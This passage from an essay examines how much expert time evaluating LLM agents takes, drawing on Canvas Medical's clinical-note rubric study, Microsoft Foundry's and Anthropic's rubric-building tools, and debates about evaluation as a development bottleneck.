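The time needed also depends on how long it takes to judge one output. *AI Evals* suggests spending 30 minutes on 20 to 50 outputs after each significant change, or 36 to 90 seconds per output. That is realistic for the main example in the interview, an assistant that exchanges messages with people looking for an apartment. But the doctors who tested the PDSQI-9 needed about ten minutes per summary. At that rate, following the guide's advice for a year would take the clinic's doctors far more than a few days:

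| Task | Notes | Doctors' hours |
|---|---|---|
| First error analysis | 100 | 17 |
| Finding 80 bad notes to tune and test one grader | About 600 | 100 |
| Reviewing 100 new notes every four weeks | 1,300 | 217 |

The total is about 330 hours, most of it upkeep. This estimate is high because the same notes can serve more than one purpose and a doctor may need less than ten minutes to judge one criterion. Even so, 30 minutes a week would cover only three notes. Shankar's figure probably suits products whose output a team member can judge at a glance.

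### Seven versions of a note-writing agent

*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports how many hours clinicians spent on an evaluator for Hyperscribe, an agent that turns the audio of a consultation into updates to the patient's chart. Canvas Medical, an American company that makes electronic health records, funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

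They assembled 823 cases, 736 from real consultations with 168 patients and 87 synthetic. For each case, two clinicians separately read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five notes from different versions of the agent, and chose the best and the worst. Each clinician then wrote a weighted rubric for that case, usually with about five criteria. The final set contains 1,646 rubrics by 20 clinicians.

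Each of these rubrics had to pass an acceptance test. A model grader used the rubric to score the best and worst notes three times each, and the best note's lowest score had to be higher than the worst note's highest. For example, a rubric would pass if the best note scored 82, 85 and 88 and the worst scored 40, 44 and 61, but it would fail if one of the worst note's scores were 83. Of the 5,797 rubrics the clinicians created, 3,060 passed.

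The test takes little effort, and it catches rubrics that a grader can't apply consistently or that omit what the clinician cared about. However, it uses the same two notes the clinician saw while writing the rubric. A clinician could pass by adding a criterion for one omission that happened to be in the worst note. The median gap of 83 points between the best and worst notes is therefore weak evidence that the rubrics rank other notes correctly. One clinician described separating two notes as finding "a distinction without meaningful difference". A stricter test would use a second pair of notes that the clinician ranked only after finishing the rubric.

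Canvas then generated ten notes per case with each of seven versions of the agent and scored them all:

| Main change | Median score | Agreement between two clinicians' rubrics | Agreement between a clinician's rubric and a model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 84.0 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Prompts and guardrails | 83.9 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Structured parameters | 83.6 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Detection by section | 83.3 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
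| Newer models | 94.7 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Different models, to save money | 94.8 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Shorter prompts | 94.3 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The agreement figures are values of Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings of the same notes. Ten notes make 45 pairs, and tau is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.55 means the rankings agree on about 35 of the 45 pairs, and 0.42 means about 32.

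Three rounds of changes to the prompts and pipeline left the median score near 84. The median rose to about 95 only when Canvas switched to newer models, and the lower quartile rose from 58.5 to 81. So the largest gain seems to have come from OpenAI's and Anthropic's work on their models.

The evaluator still helped Canvas see that three changes had done little for a typical note, and that the last two versions saved money without lowering the median by more than half a point. But Canvas probably didn't need 1,646 rubrics to notice the improvement from the newer models. A doctor comparing a few dozen pairs of old and new notes would probably have seen it.

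Agreement between the clinicians' rubrics fell as the notes improved. Shah and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect, because at least a quarter of the later notes scored 100 and notes that are all nearly perfect by the rubric's standard are hard to rank. Their explanation seems right, and it also means the evaluator has little room left to measure further improvement, so Canvas will need harder cases or stricter criteria.

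OpenAI's o3 wrote the model-generated rubrics. In the first four versions, they agreed with the clinicians' rubrics less than the clinicians' rubrics agreed with one another. In the last three, they agreed about as much or slightly more. Shah and colleagues attribute part of this change to better rubrics from the model. That is hard to accept, because o3 wrote only one rubric per case, so the rubrics apparently stayed the same while the notes changed. The o3 rubrics also did not go through the acceptance test. The researchers point out that two rubrics can rank notes identically while emphasising different aspects of care.

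### What the experts' time cost

Canvas's clinicians worked 919 hours over five months, which comes to about $92,000 at $100 an hour. At that rate, the researchers put the cost of an accepted rubric at $29.50, compared with $0.02 for one from o3. Canvas used only about half of the accepted rubrics, so each one in the final set cost about $56.

The study doesn't report engineering hours for Hyperscribe, so these figures can't show what share of the development work went into evaluation. The clinicians' time would make up 60% of the total only if all the other work took about 610 hours, or less than four months for one engineer. That seems unlikely for an agent that processes audio in five stages and can add prescriptions and laboratory orders to a chart. However, engineers also had to prepare the cases and build the grader, which would raise evaluation's share.

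Rubrics can cost far more or far less than this:

| Project | Expert hours | Rubrics | Time per rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchRubrics (Sharma and colleagues) | 2,800 | 101 | 28 hours |
| Canvas Medical (Shah and colleagues) | 919 | 3,108 | 18 minutes |
| ClinAlign (Lyu and colleagues) | 632 | 7,034 | 5 minutes |

The time per rubric differs by a factor of about 300. The ResearchRubrics experts wrote about 26 criteria per request themselves, while Canvas's clinicians wrote about five and could start from a draft. ClinAlign's physicians only corrected a model's drafts. So the time it takes to build an evaluator depends heavily on how much experts write from scratch. ResearchRubrics is also a public benchmark, which needs more polish than a company's internal tests.

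Direct judgements cost money too. Yang and colleagues used $48,500 of attorney time to collect 3,069 rubric scores and preferences, or about $16 per judgement. A law firm that wanted lawyers to judge every new version of its agent would pay again each time, whereas it could reuse a rubric for the price of the model calls.

### Software that builds the evaluator

Companies now sell tools that write much of the evaluator. In June 2026 Microsoft announced rubric evaluators for Foundry, its platform for building agents. Microsoft's *Rubric evaluators (preview)* explains that a model drafts the criteria and weights from the agent's instructions or from reference documents, and that developers can add traces of real use. A model grader then scores each criterion from 1 to 5. The overall score is the weighted average of these grades, rescaled to a maximum of 1.

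Microsoft's example is an agent that books restaurant tables. Its six criteria have weights that add up to 31, and following the restaurant's rules has a weight of 5. Suppose the agent books a table for 12 when the limit is eight, and the grader gives it 1 for following the rules and 5 for everything else:

Score = (26 × 5 + 5 × 1) ÷ 31 ÷ 5 = 0.87

The default pass mark is 0.5, so the forbidden booking passes easily. In Microsoft's example, a similar booking scores 0.35 and fails, but only because the grader also gives low marks on the other criteria. Developers can raise the pass mark, but checking the party size with code would be more reliable.

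The draft weights can cause a similar problem. Foundry gives exactly one criterion a weight of 8 to 10 and the others at most 6. The clinic's doctors would consider both allergies and doses essential, so they would have to correct the weights in any draft. Microsoft tells developers to edit the rubric and compare its scores with their own judgement on a small sample before they rely on it. The tool saves developers some writing, but they still have to validate the rubric themselves.

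Anthropic has released a similar tool for its coding agent, Claude Code. Husain (2026), in *Claude's new auto eval tool*, tried it with a colleague on conversations from an apartment-leasing assistant. Before they had read any conversations, the tool listed possible failures and had them choose one to build an evaluator for. They chose the recommended option, which concerned transferring calls to a person. The tool later prompted them to say whether they would have scored any case differently, but they couldn't answer because it had shown them only total counts of its labels, not the cases.

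The resulting evaluator combined four requirements into one verdict, although ordinary code could have checked three of them. Husain decided not to use the tool for now but expected its developer to improve it.

Husain has a competing interest, because *Evals Skills for Coding Agents* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) offers instructions for doing the same work with a coding agent. But the tool did find real problems with formatting, voice calls and transfers to staff, and Husain's review called this the strongest performance yet from a tool that looks for failures in one pass.

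That is a change from the podcast a year earlier, when Shankar offered to bet that ChatGPT would find nothing wrong with a conversation in which the leasing assistant offered a virtual tour that didn't exist. The conversation didn't contain the knowledge of the business needed to spot the error. Reference documents can now supply some of that knowledge. If tools keep getting better at finding failures, they will reduce the reading that makes up most of Husain and Shankar's 60–80%, as well as the smaller task of writing checks.

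Automatic methods still need some evidence of what people want. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generates evaluators for open-ended work such as clinical notes when human feedback is scarce. The method is designed to approximate people's judgements, so a developer would still have to collect some judgements and check the evaluators against them. The earlier RubricBench results are another reason to keep people involved, since judges did much better with human rubrics than with their own.

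Gulf Air's experience suggests that evaluating agents takes substantial work even with good tools. Microsoft reports that the airline used Foundry to develop two agents that answer managers' questions about its operations. The agents went live on 9 November 2026. The team generated about 10,000 candidate test questions and usually ran them in batches of 100. It spent weeks building this pool, reading traces and correcting the agents. Colleagues who used the agents in other ways found problems that the original tests had missed. This is a vendor's success story about one team, and it doesn't report hours, so it doesn't show how much time the tools saved.

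### The argument behind the claim

Another argument for the claim doesn't depend on anyone's estimate. Language models have made drafting easy, but most agents outside software have no ready-made evaluator. An evaluator built for one task transfers poorly to another, and each one needs repeated validation. Engineers can therefore expect to spend most of their time on evaluation.

Research on scientists gives some support to the idea that faster production moves the work elsewhere. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. Many also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The researchers conclude that as some stages of research become easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

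According to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), scientists spend some of the time AI saves them checking its work. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI helps less in the laboratory. Codreanu, quoted in Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), says that discovery still depends on tasks "that AI may not yet be very good at".

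These scientists were using AI, not building agents, and a laboratory experiment is more like a clinical trial than a rubric. The survey supports the general pattern but can't be used to estimate what percentage of an agent's development goes into evaluation.

Evaluation can take up a larger share of the work without becoming harder. Suppose an agent takes 400 hours to build and 200 to evaluate, so evaluation is a third of the total. If coding agents cut the building time to 100 hours, evaluation becomes two-thirds of the total, even though it still takes 200 hours.

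When drafting takes less effort, parts of the evaluator also take less effort to build. In the podcast, Husain described a company that took only a few hours to build its own tool for reading and labelling traces. A more serious objection is that newer models improved Canvas's notes far more than three rounds of work on the pipeline did. A small company might sometimes do better to wait for the next model than to spend months measuring the current one. It would still need to check whether the new model was better for its own users, but it could do that with something much simpler than Canvas's evaluator.

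The lack of a ready-made evaluator matters because fields that have one can move faster. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that automatic verification in formal languages such as Lean has made validation much easier in theoretical computer science and removed a critical bottleneck. It also argues that other sciences will see similar gains only if they can remove their own validation bottlenecks.

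Some developers doubt that most products need a formal evaluator. *Evals are a scam and we're being gaslit*, by the founder of a company that raised money to sell evaluation tools, argues that most teams need "logging, QA, and taste". This is partly a dispute about words, since a person with good judgement reading saved traces is already a basic evaluator. The essay's advice makes sense for the newsletter, where an editor can read every issue, but less sense for a clinic that produces thousands of notes and can't have a second doctor read each one.

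Andrew Ng makes a more moderate objection in *We Iterate on Models. We Can Iterate on Evals, Too*. He thinks many teams rely on human judgement for too long because they assume automatic evaluation requires a huge investment. He recommends starting with a few rough examples and improving the evaluator along with the agent. That should work well for catching obvious failures, but a few examples can't show whether the evaluator is accurate enough to confirm a small improvement in the agent.

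Evaluators transfer poorly between tasks but much better between versions of one agent. Each of Canvas's rubrics applies to a single consultation. General rubrics can also fail in a new setting. Shah and colleagues cite a study in which raters using the PDQI-9, a predecessor of the PDSQI-9, showed almost no agreement on notes from an emergency department. But every Canvas rubric includes a criterion for completeness and another against repeating what is already in the chart, and other clinics could reuse both.

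Canvas also used the same rubrics for all seven versions. If a doctor takes ten minutes to judge a note, reading one note per case would take 137 hours for each version, or about 960 hours for all seven. The rubrics took 919 hours, so by that measure they saved little time. They saved far more if Canvas needed scores for ten notes per case, because reading that many would have taken about 9,600 hours. A company that expects to test only two or three versions on a few hundred notes might do better to have experts read the notes.

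Repeatedly validating an evaluator adds work, but developers can choose how much to do. *Evals for Taste* (De Jonghe, 2026) describes an evaluator for a slide-making agent that measures quality, cost and speed on real user projects in under six hours after each model change. This shows how quickly an evaluator can be rerun, but rerunning it doesn't confirm that its verdicts are still right. Microsoft warns, for example, that changing a grader's prompt or pass mark can shift the scores even when the agent's behavior hasn't changed.

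Canvas likewise scored each new version without asking clinicians to review it. Its rubrics reflect the faults that clinicians saw in the notes they compared, and a new model may make different mistakes. The criteria only award points, so a note with an invented symptom could still get full marks unless a criterion rewarded leaving out invented details. The later median of 95 would be more convincing if clinicians had also read a random sample of those notes.

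Even if these premises are true, they don't show that evaluation takes more than half of the time. Developers also have to connect an agent to other systems, protect private data and deal with software that fails. Gulf Air's agents, for instance, had to query operational databases without showing users data they weren't allowed to see. For an agent like the clinic's, working out what a good note contains and where the agent falls short could well be the largest single task. Writing the rubrics and graders is probably a smaller one, especially now that a model can draft them for a few cents.
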